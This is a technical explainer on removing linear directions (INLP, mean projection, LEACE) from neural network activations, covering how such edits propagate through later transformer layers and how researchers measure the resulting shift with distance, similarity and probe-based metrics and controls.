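# What removing a linear direction from one layer of a neural network does to the layers after it

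## What it means to remove a direction from a hidden layer

To remove a direction from a hidden layer, researchers take the vector that the layer computes as the network runs, subtract the vector's component along that direction, and pass the result to the remaining layers. The subtraction takes one line of algebra, but its effect on the later layers is harder to work out, because they were trained on unedited vectors and each of them transforms the edited vector again.

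A neural network is a chain of layers, each a function whose numerical weights are learned in training. The vector that a layer produces for a given input is called its activation, or hidden state. Transformers, the networks behind most current language, speech and vision systems, first split the input into tokens (word pieces in a text, square patches in an image, short stretches of a recording) and compute a separate activation for each token at every layer. The base version of BERT, a 2018 language network that fills in missing words, has twelve layers and activations of 768 numbers. BERT is an encoder, which means it turns an input into vectors that another component, such as a classifier, can use. HuBERT is an encoder for speech, and vision transformers are encoders for images.

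An activation h is a point in a space with one dimension for each number in h. A vector u of length 1 specifies a direction in that space, and the dot product uᵀh measures how far h extends along it. A subspace is the flat space that several directions span. Many properties of an input, such as whether a word is a noun or how large a galaxy looks, follow directions closely enough that a probe (a small classifier or regression trained on the activations) can predict them.

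### Why researchers do it

A successful probe shows that a network encodes a property, but not whether the network uses it. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) proposes testing this by deleting the property from the network's activations. If BERT relies on part of speech to predict words, then deleting part of speech should make its predictions worse. If they hardly change, part of speech was not contributing much. Because any deletion can do harm, the paper also reports a control that deletes the same number of randomly chosen directions. Only damage beyond that of the control counts as evidence that the property mattered. This evidence comes from task error, not from measurements of the later activations.

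The other motive is to remove unwanted information. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, wanted classifiers that make hiring or loan decisions without conditioning on gender, race or age. They applied their projection at the end of the encoder, just before a last linear layer, and retrained that layer on the cleaned vectors. The only nonlinear step after the edit was the final choice of a label, so guarantees about linear classifiers suit this setting well. Applying the same projection after layer 4 of a twelve-layer network leaves eight more layers of nonlinear computation, and the guarantees do not extend to those.

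### Orthogonal projection

To remove a single direction u, one computes h′ = h − u(uᵀh). To remove several, one collects them as the columns of a matrix U, with every column of length 1 and at right angles to the others, and computes

h′ = h − UUᵀh

Here Uᵀh lists the component of h along each column of U. Multiplying by U turns that list back into a vector, which the formula subtracts from h. This is an orthogonal projection. It leaves everything orthogonal to the columns of U unchanged, and the result is the closest point to h that has no component along any of those columns.

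Removing a direction leaves unchanged only the components at right angles to it. The directions for two properties often overlap, so removing one also shrinks the other. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) points out that if the cosine between them is ρ, the surviving property keeps 1 − ρ² of its squared length, which is 19% at ρ = 0.9.

There is also the question of what value to leave behind. The formula sets the component to zero, and zero may be a strange value for the layer in question. Suppose the components along u cluster around 10, with a standard deviation of 1. After removal, every activation sits ten standard deviations away from the usual value. The mean-preserving version avoids this by subtracting only the deviation from the average activation m:

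h′ = h − UUᵀ(h − m)

Setting the component along U to its mean removes the differences between inputs along U as completely as setting it to zero, but preserves their average. A layer's natural distribution is the distribution of activations it produces on ordinary inputs, with no intervention. Activations outside that region, or with different statistics, are off-distribution. Keeping the mean brings the edited layer closer to its natural distribution in this respect, but the spread along U is still zero.

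### Finding the directions: INLP and mean projection

The formulas say nothing about where U comes from. Ravfogel and colleagues learn it from labelled data by iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which runs as follows:

1. Train a linear classifier, with weight matrix A, to predict the property from the activations.
2. Project every activation onto the nullspace of A, the set of vectors for which A gives zero. The classifier is now useless.
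3. Train a fresh classifier on the projected activations, and project onto its nullspace as well.
4. Repeat until a new classifier does no better than always guessing the commonest label. (Elazar and colleagues stopped within one percentage point of that level.)

A single round rarely suffices, since many different directions can each partly predict a property. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) give a geometric reason in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*. The classifier in INLP is usually a support vector machine, which finds the widest gap between two classes. Its direction therefore depends almost entirely on the points at the edges of the classes, and the bulk of the data may still separate quite well after the projection. Elazar and colleagues removed 22 directions from BERT's final activations to erase information about where phrases end, 264 for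 coarse parts of speech, and 738 out of 768 for grammatical dependency labels, the last of which left little of the activation.

Haghighatkhah and colleagues' own method, mean projection, uses the bulk of the data from the start. For two classes, it averages the activations of each class, takes the difference between the averages as the direction w, scales w to length 1, and removes it, which makes the class averages coincide. For n classes, it needs n − 1 directions. On word vectors labelled by gender, one mean projection did what took INLP 10 to 15 rounds. However, a few outliers can pull an average away from most of its class. A variant that uses a multidimensional median is less affected by outliers but takes a lot of computation in high dimensions.

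### LEACE

Least-squares concept erasure (LEACE) replaces the search with a closed formula. The paper that introduced it, *LEACE* (2023), starts from an equivalence. Linear classifiers can do no better than a constant guess, under any convex loss, exactly when all classes have the same mean activation, and this in turn holds exactly when no coordinate of the activation covaries with the label. It follows that for a two-class concept, as EleutherAI put it in a blog post, neutralising the difference-in-means direction is both necessary and sufficient. So mean projection already does the job. But many other linear maps do too, and LEACE is the one that moves the activations least, in mean squared distance:

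r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − E[x])

The symbols are these:

- x is the activation, and E[x] is its mean over the fitting data.
- W is the whitening matrix, the inverse square root of the activations' covariance matrix. Multiplying by it makes the cloud of data round, with variance 1 in every direction and no correlations.
- P is the orthogonal projection, in the whitened space, onto the directions that covary with the label.
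- W⁺ is the pseudoinverse of W, and undoes the whitening.

The formula centres the activation, whitens it, picks out the part related to the label, converts that part back to the original scale and subtracts it.

P is orthogonal only in the whitened space. Undoing the whitening stretches the space by different amounts in different directions, and right angles do not survive that, so the operation as a whole is an oblique projection. For a concept with a single label variable the formula simplifies enough to show what this means. Let c be the vector of covariances between the activation's coordinates and the label, and Σ the covariance matrix of the activations (assumed invertible). Then

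r(x) = x − c · cᵀΣ⁻¹(x − E[x]) / (cᵀΣ⁻¹c)

Like mean projection, LEACE moves the activation only along c. Mean projection subtracts the whole component along c, whereas the amount LEACE subtracts also depends on correlated components. LEACE leaves in place whatever part of the component along c can be predicted from combinations of coordinates unrelated to the label.

In the paper's four-point example, the points (1, 2) and (−1, 0) have the label +1, and (1, 0) and (−1, −2) have the label −1. The first coordinate is unrelated to the label, and the second is the sum of the first and the label. An orthogonal projection sets the second coordinate to zero, which gives a mean squared change of 2. LEACE sets it equal to the first, so (1, 2) and (1, 0) both become (1, 1). This removes the label information just as completely, with a mean squared change of 1.

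In higher-dimensional spaces, LEACE can remove far fewer directions than INLP. For 18 part-of-speech tags in BERT, twenty rounds of INLP removed 360 dimensions and a linear classifier still beat the majority guess, while LEACE removed 17. However, oblique maps such as LEACE can lengthen vectors, which orthogonal projections never do. According to *Hidden not Deleted*, a linear map that deletes one direction while leaving another fully intact must stretch some vectors by a factor of at least 1/√(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the cosine between the two directions. This factor is 2.3 when ρ is 0.9. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) also uses an oblique map, but adds the constraint that the activations' covariance with a chosen task label must not change.

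LEACE guarantees that no linear predictor of the concept does better than a constant on the data it was fitted to. On new data, the class means will agree only approximately, so the guarantee is no longer exact. Erasing a concept over a whole dataset also doesn't ensure that it is erased within each subset. Ravfogel and colleagues note that a linear predictor can fail to recover gender across all professions together and still recover it among nurses.

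Nonlinear classifiers can still separate classes that linear classifiers cannot. Suppose a coordinate is 0 for every member of one class, and −1 or +1, equally often, for members of the other. The class means are equal, so linear prediction fails, but the coordinate's absolute value separates the classes perfectly. Real activations hold information in such forms. In Ravfogel and colleagues' word vectors, INLP cut a linear classifier's accuracy on gender from 100% to 49.3%, but a small nonlinear network still reached 85.0%. Haghighatkhah and colleagues got 81.6% with a nonlinear classifier after mean projection. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) therefore chooses its orthogonal projection to match the classes' whole densities. *LEACE* conjectures that no general method can block every nonlinear classifier without damaging the activations, unless one knows in detail how the data arose.

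The next layer of the network is itself a nonlinear function. Two standard units, one that outputs max(0, x) and one that outputs max(0, −x), add up to the absolute value of x, so one layer is enough to turn the hidden information in the toy example back into something a linear probe can read. (For erasure throughout a network, *LEACE* refits the formula at each layer in turn.)

### How an untouched coordinate changes

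Almost every transformer layer normalises its input, which makes each coordinate's value depend on all the others. *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (Zhang and Sennrich, 2019) defines the simplest kind, RMSNorm, which divides each coordinate by the root mean square of all of them and then multiplies it by a learned gain. For example, with a gain of 1, the activation (3, 4) has a root mean square of √((9 + 16)/2) ≈ 3.54, so the second coordinate becomes 4/3.54 ≈ 1.13. Removing the first coordinate leaves (0, 4), which has a root mean square of √(16/2) ≈ 2.83, so the second coordinate becomes 4/2.83 ≈ 1.41. The next computation therefore receives a second coordinate 25% larger, even though the edit changed only the first.

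More generally, if an orthogonal removal takes away a fraction f of the squared length, RMSNorm multiplies what remains by 1/√(1 − f). In the example, f is 9/25. For a typical single direction out of 768, f is about 1/768, and the rest grows by less than a tenth of a percent. Removing 264 directions of average size makes the rest grow by 23%. Removing a single direction has a noticeable effect on the scale of the rest only if the activations have an unusually large component along it.

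LayerNorm, the older kind of normalization, subtracts the mean of the coordinates, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and shift (*Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) gives the full definition). Subtracting the mean can make a deleted coordinate nonzero again. For example, LayerNorm turns (3, 4, −7) into about (0.60, 0.81, −1.41), but with the first coordinate set to zero, it gives (0.22, 1.10, −1.32). *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) proves more generally that a feature with a fixed direction still has a fixed direction after LayerNorm, but its coefficient is divided by a number that depends on the entire activation.

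Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured this rescaling in a trained language model, Pythia-160M. They replaced the output of one attention head (one of several parallel units within an attention layer) and looked at the tokens where that head mattered most. The divisor shrank on 90.66% of these tokens when the replacement was the head's output from unrelated text, on 98.75% when it was the head's mean output, and on all of them when it was zero. This measures one statistic of later activations directly, but they chose the head because it showed the effect well, and they replaced its whole output instead of removing a direction. They estimated that rescaling possibly accounts for 30% of later compensation. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, found that it accounted for at most 4.5% in their experiments, which altered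 the values of one or two neurons. Such an edit presumably changes the length of the activation very little, so the two figures need not conflict.

Normalisation also limits how an edit can disrupt later layers. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) proves that the output of LayerNorm or RMSNorm always lies on a fixed ellipsoid, whose shape depends only on the learned weights. An edit before the normalisation therefore cannot give the next computation a vector whose length is outside the range the ellipsoid allows, although the vector may still lie on an unusual part of the ellipsoid.

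### The path of an edit through a transformer block

A transformer block consists of attention, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token on its own. Both add their output to the activation instead of replacing it. *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (2022) accordingly describes the hidden state as a residual stream that runs through the layers, with each layer adding to it. McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, write the block as

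y = h + F(Norm(h))

where F stands for attention and MLP together. Call the removed part r, so that the edited activation is h − r. The edited run then differs from the unedited run, after the block, by

y′ − y = −r + [F(Norm(h − r)) − F(Norm(h))]

The term −r is the residual copy. The addition carries the gap forward at full size, and if F did not react at all, every later activation would lack exactly r. The bracket holds everything that the block computes differently. (BERT normalises after the addition, so there the copied part changes scale as well.)

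Normalisation acts first inside the bracket and rescales the remaining coordinates. Attention then computes a query, a key and a value for each token, all linear functions of the normalised activation. The dot products of a token's query with all the keys are its scores. A softmax function turns these scores into weights that sum to one, and the output is the weighted sum of the values. Removing a direction changes the queries, keys and values. Because the weights must sum to one, any weight that one token loses goes to others. If the removed part was the same at every token, then (leaving the rescaling aside) removing it from the keys shifts all of a query's scores equally, which doesn't change the weights. Removing it from the queries doesn't generally shift the scores equally, so it can still change the weights.

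Attention also spreads the edit between tokens, so a researcher who edits only some of them will still find changes at the rest. *Universal Response and Emergence of Induction in LLMs* (2024) scaled down the activation of a single token at a transformer's input and traced the response at other positions, layer by layer. Information can also travel from unedited tokens back into edited ones. In BERT, for example, it could come from the special marker tokens, which Elazar and colleagues left unedited.

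In the MLP, each unit forms a weighted sum of the coordinates and passes it through a nonlinear function, often one that outputs zero for negative sums. With such a function, if r contributed 2 to a unit's sum of 0.5, removing r lowers the sum to −1.5 and the unit outputs zero. If r contributed −3 to another unit's sum of −1, removing r raises the sum to 2, and the unit adds a vector to the stream that it did not add in the unedited run. With thousands of units per layer, the result can be a combination that no ordinary input would produce.

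### What can happen further on

The change may die out in later layers. The residual connection copies it forward without shrinking it, so it dies out only if later layers add something that fills the gap or the activations grow until the gap is relatively small. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) tracked a vector that researchers had added to a language model's residual stream. Over the following layers, the cosine similarity between the perturbed and unperturbed streams climbed back towards 1, and the component along the added vector decayed exponentially. Removing a direction may not have the same effect as adding one. The evidence in two other papers comes from outputs, not later activations. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) found that training divides the activation space into large regions within which the model's output barely changes, which suggests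 why small edits can be harmless. Moving from one prompt's activation to another's typically crosses only one boundary between regions, although hundreds or thousands of MLP units switch on or off. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) found that edits to narrow subspaces shift next-token predictions only slightly, and infers from this that later layers partially repair the change.

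Alternatively, a later layer may recover the property, meaning that a refitted probe, one trained on the edited network's activations, can decode it there. A frozen probe, trained before the removal, may miss the property if it returns along a different direction. Elazar and colleagues observed recovery for part of speech in BERT. In *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model*, Zhang, Bietti and colleagues (2026) erased the apparent size of galaxies from an encoder and could decode it again one layer later. Later layers can recover a property as in the toy example with absolute values, or from other tokens through attention.

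Deleting whole components can have a related effect. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) reports that when one attention layer of a language model was ablated, another compensated. Ahmad and colleagues argue against interpreting this as a backup that switches on. They varied a true-or-false signal inside four language models by degrees, from its natural value through zero to its opposite, and measured how 81 directions in later layers affected the answer. For 68 of them, the contribution changed in proportion to the signal. Of these, 52 already opposed the signal at its natural value and opposed it less as it weakened. This evidence comes from the models' answers, and the proportionality holds only within the range of natural values; beyond full inversion the response levels off.

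The remaining possibility is that later activations go off-distribution. *LEACE* reports early experiments that erased part of speech at every layer, in which the length of the activations in some models grew without limit until the outputs were no longer valid numbers. The paper solved this by mixing in enough of an orthogonal projection to keep the total variance from rising. Most departures are less obvious, and they can coincide with recovery. A probe refitted on the edited activations can score well even if they lie far from anything the layer produces on ordinary inputs.

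## How the change in later layers is measured

Researchers run the network twice on the same inputs, once unedited and once with the direction removed, and save the activations of every layer after the edit. Comparing the two sets can show how far each activation moved, whether the edited activations still look like ones the layer produces naturally, whether the inputs keep the same arrangement relative to one another, and whether a probe can still detect the deleted property. These measures often disagree. A small change can take an activation far outside the natural distribution, and a layer can lose nearly all its dimensions while a standard measure of geometry hardly changes.

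### How far each activation moved

The simplest measure is the L2 distance ‖h′ − h‖, the length of the difference between the edited and unedited activation of the same token at the same layer. Dividing it by ‖h‖ gives the relative change, which is more informative. If the residual connections carry an edit forward at a constant size while the activations grow, the L2 distance stays the same but the relative change shrinks. Cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between h and h′, ignores length, so it would be zero for an edit that only made later activations longer.

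Both numbers need a baseline for comparison. Suppose every activation at some layer is the sum of a shared vector of length 10 and an individual vector of length 2, with all these vectors at right angles to each other. The activations for two unrelated inputs then have a cosine of 100/104, or 0.96. At this layer, a cosine of 0.96 between the edited and unedited runs means the edit changed the activation as much as swapping in a different input would, even though 0.96 is close to 1.

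Both measures also treat all directions alike, although a layer's activations vary a great deal in some directions and hardly at all in others.

### Whether the edited activations look natural

Mahalanobis distance takes account of how the layer normally varies. From a large sample of natural activations, one computes the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ. The distance of an activation h is then

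D(h) = √((h − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ))

This is the ordinary distance from the mean after whitening, so it counts standard deviations instead of raw units. For two coordinates x and y with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ, it becomes

D² = (x² − 2ρxy + y²) / (1 − ρ²)

Let ρ be 0.99, so that natural activations lie close to the line on which the coordinates are equal. The activation (1, 1) is on that line and has a Mahalanobis distance of 1.0. Setting its first coordinate to zero gives (0, 1). This moves the activation by only 1 but raises its Mahalanobis distance to 7.1, because the layer almost never produces coordinates that differ by this much. Moving the same length along the line, to about (1.71, 1.71), would raise the distance only to 1.7.

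Real layers have hundreds or thousands of coordinates, and Σ has no inverse unless the sample contains more activations than coordinates. Even then, the sample gives poor estimates of the smallest variances, which have the greatest influence on D. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) computes the distance at each layer from a trusted set of inputs, and also tries a version restricted to the top principal components, the directions with the most variance. The restricted version can miss the change caused by removing a direction. In the example above, the top component runs along the line, and the distance along that component falls from 1.0 to 0.5 while the full distance rises to 7.1. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, keep 200 principal components and add the part of the activation outside them, scaled by the smallest variance they kept,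 so the score still rises when an edit moves the activation outside those components.

Mahalanobis distance can also miss a real change. When the coordinates are uncorrelated, the squared distance D² is a sum with one term per coordinate, each the squared number of standard deviations from the mean. Mean-preserving removal of one coordinate sets its term to zero and leaves the others unchanged, so the distance never rises. Yet the edited set has zero variance along the removed direction, which no natural sample from that layer would have. With 768 coordinates, the average D² falls from 768 to 767, so a typical distance falls from about 27.71 to 27.69. Detecting the change requires comparing whole sets of activations, for instance their variances along the removed direction, rather than scoring activations one at a time.

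Wasserstein distance, also called earth mover's distance, is one such comparison. It is the smallest average distance that the activations in one set would have to move to match the other set. If an edit sets a normally distributed coordinate to its mean for every input, the Wasserstein distance is 0.80 standard deviations, the average distance of a natural value from the mean. When both sets come from the same inputs, the Wasserstein distance cannot exceed the average L2 distance, because moving each activation to its own edited version is one way to match the sets. It can be far smaller. For example, if an edit only swapped the activations of two inputs, both activations would change but the Wasserstein distance would be zero.

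Nearest-neighbour distance goes back to single activations and measures how far each one is from the closest natural activation. Unlike Mahalanobis distance, it works for clouds of any shape. If natural activations formed a ring, the empty centre of the ring would have a Mahalanobis distance of zero but a large nearest-neighbour distance. It cannot reveal a collapse, though. If an edit sent every input to the same natural activation, all the distances would be zero. (The natural set should also exclude the activation's own unedited version, or the score can never exceed the distance moved.)

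Roberts, Bevandić and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Image Similarity with Automatically Extracted Concept Activation Vectors*, report a Wasserstein score and a nearest-neighbour score for six image encoders. They made collages of four small photographs and trained sparse autoencoders on the encoders' embeddings. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few learned directions, which here stood for the objects in the photographs. They deleted an object either by subtracting its direction, scaled by its strength in that image, or by masking its quarter of the collage. The six masks were black, grey, white or random pixels, a heavy blur and an average colour. For the nearest-neighbour score, they scaled the embeddings to length 1 and compared distances to the original embeddings before and after the change. The table shows averages over 20 runs and, for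 masking, the lowest score from any of the six masks.

| Encoder | Wasserstein, direction subtracted | Wasserstein, best mask | Nearest neighbour, direction subtracted | Nearest neighbour, best mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.92 | 1.08 |
| DINOv2 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.65 | 1.06 |
| DINOv3 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.84 | 1.28 |
| ResNet50 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.86 | 1.26 |
| SigLIP | 0.14 | 0.18 | 1.08 | 1.39 |
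| ViT | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 1.22 |

These scores measure distribution shift directly. Subtracting a direction kept the embeddings closer to the natural set than masking did, by a clear margin on the nearest-neighbour score and by smaller margins on the Wasserstein score. The Wasserstein scores depend on the scale of each encoder's embeddings, so they are comparable only within a row. Masking is also an easy baseline to beat, since it destroys a quarter of the picture, and Roberts and colleagues note that their masks made the objects unidentifiable. More importantly, they edited the encoder's final output, so the scores measure only the edit itself, with no later layers to amplify or repair it.

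Liu and Chen do measure further on. At each later MLP layer they take the principal components that hold 99% of the natural variance, compute what share of the activation lies outside them, and average over layers. Their interventions mostly replace or shift activations instead of removing directions, but the same score would work for removal. (They build on work by Grant and colleagues, who found that common interventions routinely push activations off the natural distribution.)

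No published study appears to have applied one removal protocol to vision, speech and language encoders and compared the later activations. The same measures would work for all three kinds of encoder. *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Dialect Detection with Mahalanobis Distance* (2023) computes Mahalanobis distance at every transformer layer of the speech encoder wav2vec 2.0, and *Beyond Mahalanobis-Based Scores for Textual OOD Detection* (2022) uses it on BERT. *TrustMix* (Ziomek, Osborne and Teh, 2026) uses it by default for image, text and tabular data. All three papers use the distance to flag unusual inputs, not to assess edits.

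### Whether the geometry is preserved

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares how two sets of activations arrange the same inputs. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* introduced it in 2019 for comparing different networks. Let X hold the unedited activations of a layer, one row per input, and Y the edited ones, after subtracting the average of each column. Linear CKA is

CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

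where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. An equivalent procedure is to tabulate the dot products between every pair of inputs, once for each run, and take the cosine between the two tables. The result lies between 0 and 1. As *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) notes, it does not change if one rotates all the activations together or multiplies them all by the same number.

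Setting a component to zero and setting it to its mean produce activations that differ only by a constant vector. CKA subtracts the column averages, which removes that constant, so both edits give exactly the same CKA at the edited layer, even when zero is ten standard deviations from the component's usual value. CKA therefore cannot show whether activations are off-distribution.

It also depends mostly on the directions with the most variance. If the removed directions are principal components, the formula reduces to

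CKA = √(sum of squared variances that remain / sum of squared variances before)

If a layer has eleven dimensions, one with variance 90 and ten with variance 1, deleting all ten low-variance directions leaves a CKA of √(8100/8110), or 0.999, with the original layer. Deleting only the high-variance direction leaves a CKA of √(10/8110), or 0.035. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) proves that CKA depends quadratically on the variance of a perturbed component, and confirms this on five sets of neural recordings.

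Ding, Denain and Steinhardt showed in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* that common similarity measures often disagree, and they proposed judging the measures by concrete tests. *Normalized Space Alignment* (2024) uses a similar setup, deleting principal components from the activations of image classifiers. It counts the deletion as detectable once the similarity score is worse than the score between two networks trained from different random starts. The average detection threshold was 99% for CKA and 90.25% for the paper's own measure.

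One remedy is to leave out the coordinates with the highest variance before computing CKA. *How Perturbations Propagate* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a study of how typos and swapped words affect the layers of GPT-2, drops the top five from both sets of activations. A removal study should report CKA with and without these coordinates, since the removed direction may lie largely in them.

A low CKA can be misleading too. Davari and colleagues (2023), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, found ways to change the score considerably with little effect on what the network does. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) shows that adding irrelevant noise lowers the CKA between otherwise identical activations. With too few inputs, the score is too high. For two sets of independent random numbers with n inputs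 and p coordinates, linear CKA is near p/(n + p), so 768 inputs and 768 coordinates give about 0.5 for unrelated sets. More inputs reduce this error, but according to *Centered Kernel Distance* (2026), no unbiased estimator of CKA exists.

### Whether a probe can still read the property

A frozen probe, trained before the removal, shows whether that classifier still works on the edited activations. Researchers refit the probe after the removal to test whether any classifier of the same kind can detect the property in those activations.

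*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives an example in which a network stores a yes-or-no property y twice, as h = (y, y), and the probe uses the first copy. Removing that coordinate leaves (0, y). The frozen probe then fails completely, but a refitted probe recovers y from the second copy without loss. The network's answers collapse if the later layers use the first copy and stay the same if they use the second. Neither outcome shows whether the network needs y, because the layer still contains it.

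To see how often this happens, Jiang trained small networks on three tasks. In the parity task, the network reads zeros and ones and outputs at each position whether the number of ones so far is odd. In the permutation task, each token rearranges three objects, and the network tracks which of the six possible orders they are in. In the bracket task, it outputs how deeply nested the current position is. Jiang used five kinds of network: a transformer, two versions of Mamba (which carries a running state along the sequence instead of using attention), and two older recurrent designs, LSTM and GRU. Each network had four layers and activations of 128 numbers, and each combination of task and network type had four training runs.

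Removing the single direction that a probe had learned erased almost none of the information the probe was trained to read. In 58 of the 60 runs, a probe refitted at the same layer stayed within 0.02 of its starting accuracy. Its accuracy stayed at 1.000 for the transformer on brackets and went from 0.987 to 0.988 for Mamba on parity. Task accuracy fell by close to a third on brackets but by at most 4.9% on the other two tasks. Task accuracy alone would have suggested that the networks use their record of nesting depth but not their record of parity.

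Jiang then used INLP to remove directions until a refitted probe's accuracy fell to chance, with a cap of 100 directions for the small networks and 256 for two pretrained ones. Each drop in the table is the accuracy lost divided by the gap between the unedited network's accuracy and chance. A value of 1 means the network's accuracy fell to chance.

| Task and network | Directions removed (average) | Relative drop | Drop from as many random directions |
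|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, transformer | 96 of 128 | 0.95 | 0.001 |
| Parity, Mamba | 72 of 128 | 0.46 | 0.000 |
| Parity, Mamba-2 | 66 of 128 | 0.97 | 0.000 |
| Permutations, transformer | 96 of 128 | 0.97 | 0.04 |
| Brackets, transformer | 100 of 128 | 0.93 | 0.59 |
| Brackets, transformer | 32 of 128 | 0.83 | 0.04 |
| Parity, Pythia-160M | 140 of 768 | 0.71 | 0.02 |
| Parity, Mamba-130M | 255 of 768 | 0.89 | 0.01 |

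The networks did depend on the parity information that had looked unused. Across the five designs, nine of the ten combinations for parity and permutations lost between 0.78 and 0.98. The number of directions matters, because on the bracket task deleting 100 random directions out of 128 already removes more than half of the task performance. The chosen directions differ clearly from random ones only in the comparison at 32 directions. In the pretrained networks the removal was often incomplete. Only 4 of 16 runs reached chance within the budget, and refitted probes still averaged 0.54 on parity for Pythia and 0.64 for Mamba.

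The small Mamba on parity is the exception, and its results varied widely from run to run. In one run, removing 23 directions brought the refitted probe down to 0.514, against a chance level of 0.5, yet the network solved the task as well as before. A probe near chance therefore doesn't prove that the rest of the network has lost the property. The edit was at the last of the four layers, which is normally followed only by a normalisation and a linear output, so the network should need something close to a linear signal to answer correctly. Perhaps a weak one survived and the refitted probe missed it.

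All of this evidence comes from task accuracy and from probes at the edited layer. It doesn't measure how far the later activations moved from their natural distribution, but it does matter for claims that the network recovered a removed property. If a probe can still read the property at the edited layer, reading it two layers later does not show that the network rebuilt it. A claim of recovery requires a refitted probe that fails at the edited layer and another that succeeds at a later one.

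In *Beyond Accuracy*, Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues (2026) compared frozen and refitted probes in four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They used 7,500 mathematics problems and their translations to estimate ten directions that distinguish the average activations of eleven languages, then removed those directions from the activations for 250 other problems. Before removal, a probe identified the language every time. Afterwards, the frozen probe was correct 35.7% of the time for Qwen2.5, 24.3% for Qwen3 and 33.7% for GLM-Z1, but 94.6% for R1-Distill. Refitted probes were at least 99.7% accurate in every setting tested, including the removal of up to 100 directions found by a second method.

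They applied each removal to the saved activations of one layer at a time and did not pass the result on to the next layer. Their figures therefore show what can still be read from the edited layer, not how later layers respond. The frozen probe's low scores show that the activations moved relative to its decision boundaries, which can happen whether or not they left the natural distribution. The probe's accuracy is also not a reliable measure of how much was removed. For R1-Distill, it was 92.5% after removing ten directions by the second method and 99.5% after removing a hundred.

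In a separate experiment, Punglia and colleagues edited Qwen2.5 while it read the problems, weakening the language directions in the middle layers and strengthening them in the upper ones. The most accurate version raised the share of correct answers from 62.8% to 65.8%. It also made the model drift into other languages, so the share of answers both correct and in the right language fell from 62.6% to 53.8%. Giving the unedited model worked examples in English or Chinese often produced similar gains in accuracy and a much larger drift. An improvement in accuracy after a removal can therefore have little to do with the reason for removing the directions.

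### Controls

Every measure above needs a baseline that compares unedited activations with each other. The simplest way to get one is to split ordinary inputs into two halves, compute the measure between them, and report it next to the edited result. Even without an edit, activations in a layer of 768 uncorrelated coordinates are typically a Mahalanobis distance of 27.7 from the mean, and two finite samples from the same distribution always have some Wasserstein distance between them. For similarity scores such as CKA, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, recommend a random-permutation baseline, because they found that wider and deeper networks can score higher simply because of their size. Running the whole pipeline with an edit that does nothing is also a useful check. Kousar and Zia (2026) did this in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block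 Ablation Measures in MambaVision* and got identical predictions.

Random directions used for comparison should match the chosen ones in the variance they carry as well as in number. In a 768-dimensional space, a random direction carries on average 0.13% of the variance. *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces* (2025) reports that a learned direction carried between 1.63% and 4.82% in five sets of activations, more than any of 500 random directions in each. Removing one random direction is therefore a much smaller edit than removing a learned one. In an extreme case from *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), setting the top principal component of Llama-3.1-8B's activations to its mean raised the prediction loss from 2.600 to 4.610, while removing a random direction left it at 2.599. The same problem affects the language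 study, where removing ten random directions left the frozen probe at 100%. A better comparison in that study used ten high-variance directions that Punglia and colleagues found without language labels. Removing these cut the frozen probe to 36.4% for Qwen2.5, almost exactly as far as removing the language directions did.

To control for variance, Jiang drew 10,000 random directions and kept the 200 whose variance was closest to that of the probe's direction. Removing any one of these caused almost no drop. But the probe's direction usually had tens of times the variance of a random one, and Jiang relaxed the matching rule when too few candidates qualified, so some of the matches may have been loose. The controls for whole subspaces matched only the number of directions. Part of the large drops in the table could therefore come from the amount of variance removed.

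Another control shuffles the edit itself. Kousar and Zia replaced the output of a whole block in an image classifier with its average, then repeated the experiment with the coordinates of the resulting change shuffled, which keeps its length the same for every token. In the smallest version of MambaVision, a network that mixes Mamba and attention layers, the real and shuffled changes did nearly equal damage to accuracy, with average differences between −0.044 and +0.016 percentage points. Replacing MambaVision's blocks did little damage in either case, which leaves less room for a difference. In DeiT-Small, an ordinary vision transformer, the real change lowered accuracy by up to 4.2 points more than the shuffled one. For a removed direction, the equivalent control subtracts the same amount along a shuffled copy of that direction. Shuffling can put large values into coordinates that are normally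 small, so the control may be further off-distribution than the removal. Kousar and Zia added a version that flips the signs of random coordinates, which keeps each one's magnitude. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) instead removes other learned features, one after another, until their combined length matches that of the original edit.

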